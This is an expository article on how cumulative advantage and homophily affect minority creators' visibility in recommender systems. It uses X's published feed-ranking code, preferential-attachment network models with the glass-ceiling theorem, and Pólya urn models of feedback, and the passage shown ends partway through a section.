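# Cumulative advantage, homophily and the visibility of minority creators in recommender systems

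## How networks and recommenders distribute attention

A recommender system is software that selects which few items each user of an online service sees, out of far more than anyone could look through. Social networks use recommenders to fill feeds, and music services use them to suggest songs, so these systems largely determine which creators get an audience. Attention was very unequal long before they existed, and network scientists have a well-developed explanation. People link to those who already have many links (cumulative advantage) and to those who resemble them (homophily). Together these tendencies can leave a minority, meaning the smaller of the groups being compared whatever its size in society, nearly absent from the most visible positions. It is less clear whether this explanation holds when a machine-learned model distributes attention, because the model learns from data that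 its own recommendations helped create.

### One post's path through a feed

A potter with 400 followers posts a photograph of a new glaze on X, formerly Twitter. X is a convenient example because the company has published much of the code behind its For You feed, most fully in August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the company said it wanted people to be able to judge for themselves whether the platform limits their reach. An hour after the potter posts, somebody who doesn't follow the potter opens the app, and X assembles a feed for that person.

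A recommender starts by collecting candidate posts. In X's system, as described in the notes to its code (X, 2026), a component called Thunder fetches recent posts from accounts the viewer follows, and another called Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix turns the viewer's history of likes, replies and shares into a vector (a list of numbers), does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose vectors best match the viewer's. A photograph of ceramics from an account the viewer doesn't follow has to come in through Phoenix. It probably will if the viewer has lately been liking ceramics, but if it isn't retrieved, the viewer won't see it. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and anything the viewer has already seen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which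 50 remain after ranking and 35 reach the screen.

The ranker is the model that scores candidate posts to order the feed. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. For each post, it predicts the probability that the viewer will like, reply to, repost or report it, among other actions. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds the results to get the post's score. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for a Russian security news site, lists the August weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and minus 234 for a report.

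Suppose the model gives the photograph a 4% chance of a like, 0.5% each for a reply and a repost, 0.1% for a copied link and 0.002% for a report. The score is then 0.020 + 0.025 + 0.005 + 0.020 − 0.005, or about 0.065. X multiplies this by 0.75 because the viewer doesn't follow the potter, which leaves 0.049. (The weight on reports looks brutal, but a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would hardly register.)

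Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out that the probabilities in this sum are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. X revises these weights, and a reply's weight was 13.5 in the 2023 release and 5 in August 2026. A group of creators could therefore lose exposure (the number of times users see a creator's content) for either of two reasons, which would need different remedies. The model may underestimate how much people will like their posts, or their audiences may tend to react in ways that X values less.

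A score of 0.049 may well be too low for a post to be selected. But X also uses exploration, showing items whose appeal is still uncertain in order to learn about them. Under the August settings, a post less than a day old, with fewer than 1,000 views and an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, could be lifted to about the 15th or 16th slot. These details change quickly. Mick, an X user, puts the follower limit at 50,000 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of a later release, and adds that X now tests such posts only on people who read their language. If that is right, the potter competes for the slot with accounts more than a hundred times larger. X also counters concentration at the top by reducing the score of each further post by the same author within one feed, to 62.5% of its original value for the second post and eventually to 25%.

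Suppose the photograph gets the 16th slot, the viewer likes it, and X logs the like. The production model "is trained continuously on real-time data", according to *Phoenix*, the technical notes that X published with it, and its inputs include learned vectors for authors as well as posts. The like can therefore raise the model's predictions for the potter's next posts. If the photograph had ranked 60th, this viewer could not have liked it in the feed, and the model would have had no reaction to learn from.

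Rankings determine what users can engage with, and that engagement trains the next ranker, creating a feedback loop. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) treat this loop as a general feature of recommenders and note that outsiders can observe little of it. Research data typically record what users chose, but not the recommendations that preceded the choice or the retraining that followed. X's notes are unusual in disclosing the continuous training, but they don't include the share of training data that comes from posts the ranker itself placed. Some of the data must come from elsewhere, since people also reach posts through links and profile pages. X deliberately limits which negative reactions affect ranking. According to Antipov, a report does so only if the post reached the person through the home feed, which weakens organised reporting campaigns.

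Published code is imperfect evidence of what a platform does. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 release backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 places where live code depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. Ranking and filtering were among the hardest parts to inspect. The August 2026 release included the weights and the training code, but outsiders still can't confirm that X runs what it published. LinkedIn's feed has a similar general design. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe a transformer that ranks most of the feed's traffic.

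### Cumulative advantage

X's scoring formula has no term for the number of likes a post already has. That seems to set it apart from the oldest explanation of unequal attention, which several people worked out in largely unrelated fields.

In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule proposed that a genus with more species gains new ones faster, because any species can give rise to another. He used this to explain why most biological genera contain very few species while a handful contain hundreds. Herbert Simon applied similar mathematics to word frequencies, city sizes and incomes in 1955. In his model of a text, the more often a word has already appeared, the more likely it is to be the next word. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the idea its best-known name, the Matthew effect, in 1968, when he observed that famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. The name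 comes from the verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have receive more. In 1976 Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, built a model in which papers with many citations collect further citations faster. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert applied the rule to a growing network, in which each new node links to existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree, the number of links they already have. They called this preferential attachment and showed that it produces a few highly connected hubs and many nodes with hardly any links.

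Merton's version of cumulative advantage includes the claim that recognition exceeds merit. The other versions don't require a claim about merit. In Barabási and Albert's model, nodes do not differ in quality, and the hubs are mostly the nodes that arrived early.

Preferential attachment also doesn't require anybody to count links. A newcomer who picks an existing link at random and follows it to its end will arrive at a node with 20 links twice as often as at a node with 10. Popularity could therefore still have an effect on X even though its formula has no like count, either through the vectors that the model learns for authors or through position on the page. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, give search engines as an example of the effect of position, since the top results attract a disproportionate share of clicks and links, which leads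 to cumulative advantage. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) extends this reasoning to creators, on the grounds that early engagement brings promotion, which brings more engagement. The strength of this effect depends on how much a model's predictions respond to popularity and how much to the individual viewer's taste.

### Homophily

The standard reference on homophily is *Birds of a Feather*, a 2001 review by the sociologists Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook. They found that people's ties, from marriage to acquaintance, connect similar people far more often than chance would, and that race and ethnicity create the deepest divisions, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender.

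Group sizes alone produce a lot of contact within groups. If 80% of a platform's users belong to the majority and everyone chooses contacts at random, majority members will find 80% of their contacts in their own group and minority members 20%. McPherson and his co-authors call this baseline homophily, and the excess over it inbreeding homophily. In models of minority visibility, homophily means only the excess. They stress that even the excess doesn't come only from personal preference, since schools, workplaces and neighbourhoods also bring similar people together.

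A common index, which goes back to the sociologist James Coleman, measures how far a group's share of in-group contacts exceeds its share of the population, then divides that excess by the largest excess possible. If the minority is 20% of the population, minority members with 40% of their contacts in their own group score (40 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.25. Majority members with 85% score (85 − 80) / (100 − 80), also 0.25. The two groups therefore favor their own members equally relative to their opportunities, even though the majority's raw percentage is more than twice as high.

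A ranked feed makes preference harder to measure because the ranker determines which posts users see and can like. Suppose a minority user on the same platform gives 40% of their likes to minority creators. Compared with the minority's share of the population, that is a clear preference. But if minority creators also wrote 40% of the posts in that user's feed, the likes show no preference. A researcher who has the likes but not the feeds can't distinguish these cases, and the same problem affects a model trained on the likes without correcting for what people saw.

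### Measuring who is visible

Karimi and colleagues define visibility as the attention a person or group receives compared with the attention expected from their prevalence or intrinsic value, and they concede that both benchmarks are open to dispute. Prevalence is the easier one to count. Measured against prevalence, a visibility gap is the difference between a group's share of exposure, or of the top ranks, and its share of creators. A gap doesn't by itself show unfairness, because one group may post less.

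A hypothetical platform with ten creators, three of them from the minority, is enough to show how the usual measures work. The ten creators have 300 followers in total, and their posts receive 1,000 exposures in one week.

| Creator | Group | Followers (degree) | Exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | majority | 90 | 300 |
| B | majority | 60 | 150 |
| C | majority | 20 | 110 |
| D | minority | 10 | 105 |
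| E | minority | 10 | 100 |
| F | minority | 10 | 95 |
| G | majority | 40 | 60 |
| H | majority | 30 | 50 |
| I | majority | 20 | 30 |
| J | majority | 10 | 0 |

The minority makes up 30% of creators and gets 30% of exposures, and the average creator in either group gets 100. The median minority creator also gets 100, compared with 60 for the median majority creator. Yet the top three creators all belong to the majority, because exposures range from 0 to 300 among majority creators but cluster in the middle among minority creators. The measured gap between the groups can therefore be zero or as large as possible, depending on whether one compares averages or the top three.

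With so few creators, the absence could be due to chance. If the ten were ranked at random, the top three would include no minority creators about 29% of the time. On a platform with 1,000 creators and the same proportions, a random ranking would practically never leave minority creators out of the top 100.

The minority's share of degree is different again, at only 30 of the 300 follower links, or 10%, so its exposure is three times what its follower links alone would predict. On a purely chronological feed of followed accounts, with everyone posting and reading equally, exposure would track degree. A ranker that recommends strangers can make exposure differ from degree, so a result about degree in a network doesn't automatically apply to exposure on a platform.

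The Gini coefficient measures concentration, from 0 when everyone has equal exposure to nearly 1 when one creator has all of it. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for items, which also works for creators. With the ten creators ranked from least to most exposure, the coefficient is the sum of their exposures multiplied by −9, −7, −5 and so on up to +9, divided by ten times their total exposure. Here it is 3,980 / 10,000, or about 0.40. Coverage, the share of creators whom at least one user sees, is 90%, because J reached nobody.

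Neither the Gini coefficient nor coverage measures how exposure is divided between groups. If A and D swapped exposures, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.40, but the minority's share would rise from 30% to 49.5%. Coverage is even cruder, since a single exposure for J would bring it to 100%. An intervention can therefore improve both measures without changing the visibility gap between groups.

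Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to show popular items more than users' preferences justify. One measure that Schirmer and colleagues review compares the popularity of a user's past choices with that of the system's recommendations. If a listener's past songs average 1,000 plays and the recommended songs average 1,500, the "popularity lift" is 0.5. Popularity bias harms a minority as a group only where its members are scarce among popular creators, as women are among popular recording artists.

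### Three possible answers

If the ten creators continue for another year under pure preferential attachment, the next new follower goes to A with probability 30% and to one of the three minority creators with probability 10%. Homophily raises or lowers these probabilities, depending on its strength and the sizes of the groups. Would a learned ranker, retrained on the engagement that its own rankings produced, lead to the same distribution of followers?

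The network model may also apply to recommender systems. If so, the ranker would mostly reproduce its users' habits of following well-known creators and engaging with members of their own group, and minority creators' visibility would still depend on group size and homophily.

Another view is that the learned ranker strengthens cumulative advantage. A creator with a small early lead gets higher predictions, then more exposure, then more engagement in the training data. This can happen within days and across millions of feeds, whereas a reputation used to spread one link at a time.

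A learned ranker could break cumulative advantage. Because it scores each post separately for each viewer, it can in principle find the few thousand people who care about a potter's glazes before the potter becomes famous. Followers and an early start would then matter less.

X's code supports each of these views. The 0.75 multiplier for strangers' posts ties exposure to existing follows, continuous training could let early leads grow, and Phoenix's search reaches well beyond the people a viewer follows. Which of these effects dominates depends on what the model has learned from its logs, which can't be determined from the code.

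## The network model: why a homophilic minority can end up with fewer links

Under pure preferential attachment, the next new follower on the ten-creator platform has a 30% chance of following A and a 3.3% chance of following the minority creator D. *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks* (Karimi, Génois and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard method for calculating how homophily changes these chances. It divides the nodes of Barabási and Albert's growing network into two groups and adds a number, h, for how strongly people prefer their own group.

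### The rule for a new link

Nodes join the network one at a time. Each belongs to the minority with probability f and to the majority with probability 1 − f, and each links to a few nodes that are already there. The probability that newcomer j links to node i is

h_ij × k_i / (the sum of the same product over all existing nodes)

where k_i is the degree of node i, and h_ij is j's preference for i's group. In the simplest version, h_ij equals h if the two belong to the same group and 1 − h if they don't. When h is 0.5, groups make no difference and the model reduces to Barabási and Albert's. When h is 1, people link only within their own group. Below 0.5 they prefer the other group, which network scientists call heterophily.

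The parameter h is a weight, not the percentage of links that stay within a group. At h = 0.8, a newcomer is four times as likely to choose a member of their own group as an equally well-connected member of the other group.

Suppose the next person to join the ten-creator platform follows one creator, and h is 0.8. If this person belongs to the minority, D has a weight of 8 from 10 followers, and A has a weight of 18 from 90 followers. The ten creators' weights total 78, so D's chance of being followed is 10% and A's is 23%. The newcomer is more than twice as likely to follow A, despite a fourfold preference for D's group. If the newcomer belongs to the majority, A's chance is 32% and D's is 0.9%.

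### The minority's share of all links

Suppose the minority makes up 20% of the nodes in a large network and so far has 20% of all degree. (Each link adds one to the degree of both nodes it connects.) Then 100 newcomers arrive, 20 from the minority and 80 from the majority, and each makes one link. Without homophily, the minority would receive 20 of these links, 4 from minority newcomers and 16 from majority newcomers.

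When h is 0.8, minority newcomers divide their links evenly between the groups, because 0.8 × 20% equals 0.2 × 80%. The minority gets 10 links from them. But it gets only 4.7 from majority newcomers, who weight the minority at 0.2 × 20% and their own group at 0.8 × 80%. The minority therefore gets 6 more links from its own newcomers than it would without homophily, but loses more than 11 from majority newcomers.

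The loss then compounds. With fewer links, minority nodes attract the next newcomers less, so their share keeps falling until it reaches a level that reproduces itself. Let s be the minority's share of all degree. Each new link adds two ends, so at this level the minority must gain 2s ends for every new link:

2s = f + f × hs / [hs + (1 − h)(1 − s)] + (1 − f) × (1 − h)s / [(1 − h)s + h(1 − s)]

The three terms on the right are the link ends that minority newcomers contribute by making links, the ends the minority receives from its own newcomers, and the ends it receives from majority newcomers. (Karimi and colleagues write C for 2s.) With f = 0.2 and h = 0.8, the solution is s = 0.162. Of the 200 ends of 100 new links, the minority gets 20 from the links its newcomers make, 8.7 from links within the group and 3.7 from the majority. The total is 32.4, so a group with 20% of the members ends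 up with about 16% of the degree.

This figure slightly overstates how well the minority attracts links, because it includes the links that minority members make themselves. They receive only 12.4% of new links. The model treats all links as mutual, which suits friendships and co-authorships, but following an account on X doesn't give the follower a new follower in return. For creators, 12.4% is therefore probably the more relevant number, although a model with one-way links would give a somewhat different one, because newcomers would respond only to follower counts.

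### How fast an early lead grows

The same arithmetic determines how quickly any one node gains links. After t newcomers have each made one link, the minority's members have 0.324t link ends in total, and the next newcomer is expected to give them 0.124 more. That is 0.124 / (0.324t), or about 0.383/t, for each existing end, so a minority node with k links can expect to gain 0.383k/t. When the network grows by 1%, a minority node's degree therefore grows by about 0.38%. A majority node's degree grows by about 0.52%, since 0.876 / 1.676 is about 0.52.

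The difference compounds as the network grows. A node's degree rises in proportion to t^β, where β is 0.383 for the minority and 0.523 for the majority. If the network grows a hundredfold, the degree of an early minority node grows 5.8-fold (100^0.383), while that of a majority node of the same age grows 11.1-fold. Without homophily, both would grow tenfold. To match the majority node's growth, the minority node would have had to join when the network was about 1/540 of its current size.

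As in Barabási and Albert's model, nodes don't differ in quality, so all of this disadvantage comes from the linking rule. The model therefore shows that a gap can arise without any difference in merit, but it can't show whether a particular gap arose that way.

### Gains from mixing, losses from moderate homophily

The table below gives solutions to the equations for a 20% minority at other values of h. The last two columns show the factor by which an early node's degree grows while the network grows a hundredfold.

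| h | Minority's share of all degree | Growth, minority node | Growth, majority node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (links only across groups) | 50% | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 41% | 32 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 (no preference) | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| 0.95 | 19% | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 1 (links only within groups) | 20% | 10 | 10 |

The table shows that a minority can gain far more links from heterophily than it can lose from homophily. This is because when every link crosses between groups, half of all link ends belong to the minority, however small it is, and are shared among few people. Homophily also affects the two groups unequally. At h = 0.8, the average minority member has 19% fewer links than in a network without preferences, while the average majority member has only 5% more, a change most of the majority would hardly notice.

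The reason the minority recovers as homophily gets stronger is less obvious. In a 2022 review, Karimi and colleagues explain the low point by the conflicting pulls on minority newcomers, who prefer their own group but are also drawn to the best-connected nodes, most of which belong to the majority. The link counts support this explanation. Between h = 0.5 and h = 0.8, the links that the minority receives from 80 majority newcomers fall from 16 to 3.7, while those from its own 20 newcomers rise only from 4 to 8.7. At h = 0.8, majority newcomers rarely link to the minority, but minority newcomers still link to the majority more than half the time. As h rises from 0.8 to 1, the minority therefore loses only the remaining 3.7 links from majority newcomers and gains 11.3 from its own.

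Karimi and colleagues find that the minority does worst when homophily (h) is about 0.8. For a 20% minority, the equations give a slightly lower value, near 0.75, but the minority's share of the degree differs by only 0.2 percentage points between the two. Group size matters more: at h = 0.8, a 10% minority has 7% of the degree, which is 30% below its proportional share, compared with 19% below for the 20% minority.

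At h = 1, a minority creator has as many links as anyone else, but they all lead to other members of the minority, so the creator's reach is still limited. Karimi and colleagues also simulated how a piece of information spreads through networks of 2,000 nodes, where each informed node had a 20% chance of passing it along any link. Once h exceeded about 0.9, information took far longer to cross between the groups, and at h = 1 it never did.

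Other models differ on when more homophily helps. *Stronger together?* (2024), an analysis of "the homophily trap", finds that a group's preference for its own members reduces its visibility only when the group makes up less than 25% of the network. By contrast, *Emergence of Structural Disparities in the Web of Scientific Citations* (2026) finds that small and highly homophilic groups can dominate.

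### The top ranks and the glass ceiling

On average, the gap between the groups looks modest. If each newcomer makes 10 links, the average minority node ends up with about 16 links and the average majority node with about 21. In Karimi and colleagues' simulations of 5,000 nodes, the gap was much larger among the best-connected nodes, and it widened as they restricted the comparison to a smaller top group.

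This happens because a node that joined when the network was x times smaller has about x^β times its original number of links. The nodes with the most links are therefore very old, and the difference in β between the groups has had the most time to affect them. At h = 0.8, this formula gives a 20% minority about 10% of the places in the top tenth of nodes, 5% in the top hundredth and 2% in the top thousandth. But a randomly chosen minority node still has more links than a randomly chosen majority node about 42% of the time. A survey of typical creators could therefore find near parity on a platform with hardly any minority creators among its stars.

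A few years earlier, Avin, Mathieu and colleagues (2015) proved in *Homophily and the Glass Ceiling Effect in Social Networks* that this decline continues toward zero. In their model, a newcomer belongs to the minority with probability r and picks an existing node with probability proportional to its degree. The newcomer always links to a node from its own group, but links to one from the other group only with probability ρ. If no link forms, it picks again. This is equivalent to Karimi and colleagues' rule with ρ = (1 − h)/h, so an h of 0.8 corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

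The theorem holds for any r above 0 and below one half and any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. As such a network grows without limit, three things are true of it:

- The average minority node has fewer links than the average majority node (power inequality).
- One can choose a degree threshold, rising as the network grows, above which the number of majority nodes increases without limit while the ratio of minority to majority nodes goes to zero (a tail glass ceiling).
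- The average squared degree of the minority, divided by that of the majority, also goes to zero (a strong glass ceiling). Squaring gives the best-connected nodes most of the weight.

Avin and colleagues model the network as an urn in which each link adds two balls, coloured by the groups at its ends. They show that the minority's fraction of the balls converges to a fixed value below r, whatever the urn contained at the start. They then show that degrees in each group follow a power law, with the number of nodes of degree k proportional to k^−(1 + 1/β). The exponent 1 + 1/β is 3 for both groups without homophily. With homophily, it is above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority (3.6 and 2.9 in the worked example). As the network grows, the average squared degree keeps growing if the exponent is below 3 and levels off if it is above 3.

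Equal group sizes, no homophily or total homophily would each prevent a glass ceiling in this model. If newcomers choose uniformly at random instead of by degree, the theorem rules out only the strong version. *Chasm in Hegemony* (2021) concludes that in networks combining preferential attachment with an equal-chance mechanism, a tail glass ceiling requires homophily in the preferential part. This suggests that on a platform, homophily matters most where users choose among creators who are already popular.

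The homophily in the theorem puts the minority at a disadvantage even though it applies equally to both groups and every newcomer gets a link. Avin and colleagues use the example of doctoral students choosing supervisors in a field where most students are men. Every student finds a supervisor, but a female professor who misses out on some of the male applicants loses far more potential students than a male professor who misses out on some of the female ones. Preferential attachment then makes later students less likely to choose her because she has fewer students.

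The ratio of minority to majority nodes above a given threshold of links can approach zero very slowly as the threshold rises. At h = 0.8 with a 20% minority, the ratio halves each time the threshold rises by a factor of 2.7. With a 30% minority and a ρ of 0.7, one of the cases that Avin and colleagues simulate, the threshold has to rise about eighteenfold for the ratio to halve. The gap on a finite platform can therefore be fairly mild even if the ratio goes to zero in an infinite network, so the strength of homophily matters a great deal in practice.

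### Tests on real networks

Karimi and colleagues compared the model with four real networks. For each, they estimated h separately for the two groups from the number of links within and between them, then simulated 100 networks with those values and compared their top ranks with those of the real network. The first version of the paper, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017), did not include the dating site.

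The most heterophilic network covers 16,730 sex workers and clients in Brazil. Sex workers are the smaller group, at 40% (the 2017 version swaps the two labels). Every link joins a sex worker to a client, so h is 0. The smaller group is over-represented among the people with the most links, as the model predicts. The same is true of a dating site with 29,341 users, where h is about 0.2 for both groups.

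In a co-authorship network of 280,200 computer scientists, 23% were women, and homophily was mild, at 0.57 for women and 0.56 for men. With these values, the equations predict that women have about 21% of the total degree. In the actual network, women's share of the top ranks was slightly below their share of the population.

The most homophilic example is a network of 1,853 physics papers linked by citations. Papers on classical statistical mechanics are the minority, at 37%. Their homophily h is 0.8, compared with 1.0 for papers on quantum statistical mechanics, so the classical papers cite some quantum papers but are almost never cited by them. The equations give the classical papers 31% of the total degree, and they were heavily under-represented at the top of the degree ranking.

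Most of the observed ranks fell within one standard deviation of the simulations, which is impressive for such a simple model. But the test is weaker than it looks, because the link counts used to estimate h also fix each group's total share of the degree, so the model was almost certain to match that share. In the Brazilian network, the smaller group must have exactly half, regardless of anyone's habits. A stronger test is whether preferential attachment distributes that total correctly within each group. It seems to, but there are only four networks, and only the citation network has strong homophily. In that network, the subfields could also differ in age or in how often their papers cite others, and Karimi and colleagues treat citations as mutual links although they run only one way.

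Avin and colleagues tested their prediction on supervision in computer science. They used publication records to infer 389,296 student–supervisor links among 434,232 researchers. Women were 21% of the researchers and had an average of 1.48 links, against 1.87 for men. The network had 101,607 links between a man and a woman, fewer than the roughly 111,000 that random pairing would have produced after allowing for women having fewer links. The proportion of women fell steadily as the number of links rose, and the power-law exponents differed in the predicted direction (2.91 for women and 2.58 for men).

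The largest drop in the share of women, from 21% to below 15%, comes between researchers with one link and those with at least two. This is roughly the step from having been a student to supervising one. Women leaving academia after a doctorate would produce the same drop even without homophily. Avin and colleagues acknowledge this "leaky pipeline" as a possible cause, and note that the glass ceiling might itself encourage people to leave.

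*Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* (Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of the model with data so far. It adds triadic closure, people's tendency to link to friends of friends, and fits the extended model to fifty years of collaboration and citation networks in physics and computer science. In the 2025 preprint, the variant in which popularity and gender affected all choices, including those among friends of friends, was the best of four for every network and decade. The estimated gender homophily was mild. Women had fewer links than men in every network and decade, except in physics citations from the 1990s onwards.

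In Bachmann and colleagues' simulations, homophily produces most of the gap between groups, and preferential attachment produces most of the concentration of links, measured by the Gini coefficient. Preferential attachment also slightly narrows the gap between groups. This seems to contradict Avin and colleagues' theorem because the two use different measures. Bachmann and colleagues measure how often a random minority node has more links than a random majority node, which mostly compares ordinary members, whereas the theorem is about the nodes with the most links.

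A group can end up with fewer links because of homophily on a different attribute. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) shows that if people prefer others who share a second attribute, members of the larger category of that attribute get more links, and so does any group over-represented in that category. If women musicians mostly worked in a less common genre and listeners stuck to their genres, women could end up less visible even on a platform where nobody paid attention to gender.

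### From a network to a platform

The best argument for applying the model to recommender systems is that its equations contain only probabilities, so they don't depend on who or what does the choosing. If a ranker and its users together make the chance of engaging with a creator proportional to h_ij × k_i, then the 16% share, the growth rates and the glass ceiling follow.

Each part of the model has a plausible counterpart on a platform like X:

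| In the model | On a platform | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer makes links | A user likes posts and follows accounts | Users and creators divide into groups in the same proportions |
| Degree, k | A creator's past engagement and followers | Past attention never loses its effect |
| Links in proportion to k | Exposure that rises with past engagement | Attention is proportional to past attention |
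| Preference, h | Users' preference for their own group, as the ranker learns it from their behaviour | The preference stays the same |
| One linking rule for all members of a group | The ranked feed | The ranker doesn't distinguish between members of the same group |
| A growing network | New engagement and continuous retraining | The process runs for long enough |

Several of these matches are close. Exposure depends partly on existing follows. X, for example, lowers the ranking scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A ranker trained on likes will also learn that members of a group tend to like each other's posts, even without group labels. And a platform's recorded engagement can grow a hundredfold in far less time than an academic field needs to grow by that much.

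There is some evidence of homophily on real platforms. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) describes data that Columbia University researchers collected from about 550,000 Instagram users in 2014, before automated prompts made it easier to connect with friends of friends. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, and women were 1.1 times as likely to engage with other women as with men. If these ratios allow for group sizes, they correspond to h values of about 0.55 and 0.52, well below the 0.8 in the worked example. In the model, even an h of 0.55 would reduce a 20% minority to about 13% of the top hundredth by number of links, though it would still have 18% of all links.

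But women were the larger group in this sample, at 54%, and they got less engagement, with 48% receiving at least 10 likes or comments compared with 52% of men. The simple model, with equal homophily in both groups, predicts the opposite. The prediction reverses if the model assumes men are more homophilic than women, as they were in this sample, but the predicted gap is only about one percentage point. The observed gap was four points, so most of the difference probably had some other cause.

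### What the comparison assumes

The model describes a platform only if new attention is proportional to past attention. If a creator with twice the engagement gets less than twice the new exposure, the leaders pull away more slowly. Bachmann and colleagues found that links became less concentrated when they replaced some of the direct preferential attachment with random choices among friends of friends, which favour well-connected people less than proportionally. X's discount on repeated posts by one author and its slot for small accounts also tend to make attention less concentrated.

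Links in the model are also permanent. The early majority node multiplies its degree by 11 because every link it received keeps attracting others. Bachmann and colleagues list this permanence among the limits of their version, since people break ties and leave networks. Follows are fairly durable, but posts are short-lived, and X filters old ones out of its feed. Last year's popularity helps a creator only as far as it persists in follower counts and in what the ranker has learned about them. If it fades quickly, an early start helps much less, and the top-ranked creators would change more often than in the model.

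Karimi and colleagues also give every member of a group the same fixed preference, h, but a feed can alter the habits it learns from. Majority users who rarely see minority creators have few chances to develop a taste for them, which would raise the effective h over time. A ranker that shows people a wider range of creators than they would find on their own might lower it.

The table's first condition deserves more attention than it gets in this literature. In the model, f is both the minority's share of the nodes that receive links and its share of the newcomers who make them. On a platform, these two shares can differ widely. Suppose minority creators were 20% of all creators and began with 20% of the attention, but half of the audience belonged to their group. At h = 0.8, they would receive about 28 of the next 100 links, compared with 15 if the audience were also 20% minority, so homophily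 would work in their favor. The prediction that a small group of creators loses out therefore depends on the group also being a small part of the audience.

*A Directed, Bi-Populated Preferential Attachment Model* (2021) works out conditions for a glass ceiling in networks like Twitter's, where links are one-way and existing members keep adding them. *Inequality and inequity in network-based ranking and recommendation algorithms* studies rankings computed from such networks and finds that when both groups are homophilic, a minority gets its fair share only if it is more homophilic than the majority.

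The model's least realistic assumption for a modern feed is that ranking isn't personalised. In the model, every majority newcomer has the same 0.9% chance of following D, even one who often likes photographs of pots. Two minority creators with equal followings are also interchangeable, whatever they make. X's ranker instead makes a separate prediction for each viewer and post. If those predictions depend mainly on an author's popularity and on what the viewer's group tends to like, treating everyone in a group alike is a reasonable simplification. If they reflect individual tastes that cut across groups, h and k leave out most of what determines who sees the potter's work.

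## The case that a ranker trained on its own output strengthens the advantage of early winners

Suppose that a ranker's predictions depend mainly on how popular an author already is. The simplest model of what follows is an urn of coloured balls, with no network. Eggenberger and Pólya introduced it in 1923, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018), two years before Yule's work on species.

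### Luck that lasts

Two equally good potters join a platform, and each gets one like. We can model their likes as balls in an urn, starting with one red ball for the first potter and one black ball for the second. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with a new ball of the same colour, so each potter's chance of getting the next like equals their share of the likes so far. If the first potter gets the first new like, their chance of getting the next one rises from one half to two thirds.

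The shares eventually settle, but nobody can predict where. Every split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one potter ends up with more than three quarters of all the likes. The split has no tendency to return to equality, since a potter with 80% of the likes can expect 80% of the next ones. Nearly all the luck that matters comes early. If each potter had started with ten likes, the chance of such a lopsided result would have been about 2%.

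The urn doesn't favour the larger group. If the 300 followers on the ten-creator platform were balls in an urn, the minority would start with 10% of them and, in 19 runs out of 20, end up with between about 7% and 14%. Cumulative advantage of this kind makes a group's starting position permanent but doesn't worsen it. In Karimi and colleagues' model, it is homophily that worsens the minority's position.

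### When attention rises faster than popularity

The urn model distributes attention in exact proportion to past attention. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) analyses what happens when attention is not distributed proportionally. In the most common version of its model, a creator's chance of getting the next like is proportional to α × k^a, where k is the number of likes the creator already has, α is the appeal of the creator's work and the exponent a is the strength of the feedback. The table shows three cases for two creators, one of whom has 60 of the first 100 likes.

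| Exponent a | Leader's chance of the next like | Long run, equal appeal | Long run, one creator slightly more appealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | Equal shares | The better creator has a somewhat larger share |
| 1 | 60% | A random, lasting split | The better creator's share approaches 100% |
| 2 | 69% | One creator gets all but a finite number of likes | Either creator may win |

When the exponent is below 1, the leader gets a smaller share of new likes than of existing ones, so their lead in share shrinks, though this may be very slow. At an exponent of 0.9, the gap in share between two equally appealing creators halves only when the total number of likes grows about a thousandfold. The creator who is behind may well give up long before that.

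When the exponent is above 1, an early lead can outweigh better work. Suppose the exponent is 2 and both creators already have many likes. The creator whose work is 10% less appealing will almost certainly take over if they start with more than 52.6% of the likes.

A feed that shows only the top few items resembles this last case, because a tiny difference in rank can decide whether anybody sees a post. Suppose a feed has one free slot and gives it to whichever of two creators has more likes. With 51 likes against 49, the leader gets the slot every time. Under the power rule, the exponent would have to be about 115 for the leader to get even 99% of the attention. Gottfried and Grosskinsky also cover very steep feedback, where the weight on past attention grows exponentially. If the creators are already well established, the one in front will very probably win every later round, regardless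 of differences in appeal.

X's feed is less extreme than this because each viewer sees a different selection of posts. A post that just misses the cut for one person may be near the top for another. The cut-off produces overall winners only to the extent that the same creators rank highest in most people's feeds.

### No data on what the feed leaves out

A ranker that predicts reactions has a different problem, which the urn doesn't capture. The platform learns how people react to a post only by showing it to them.

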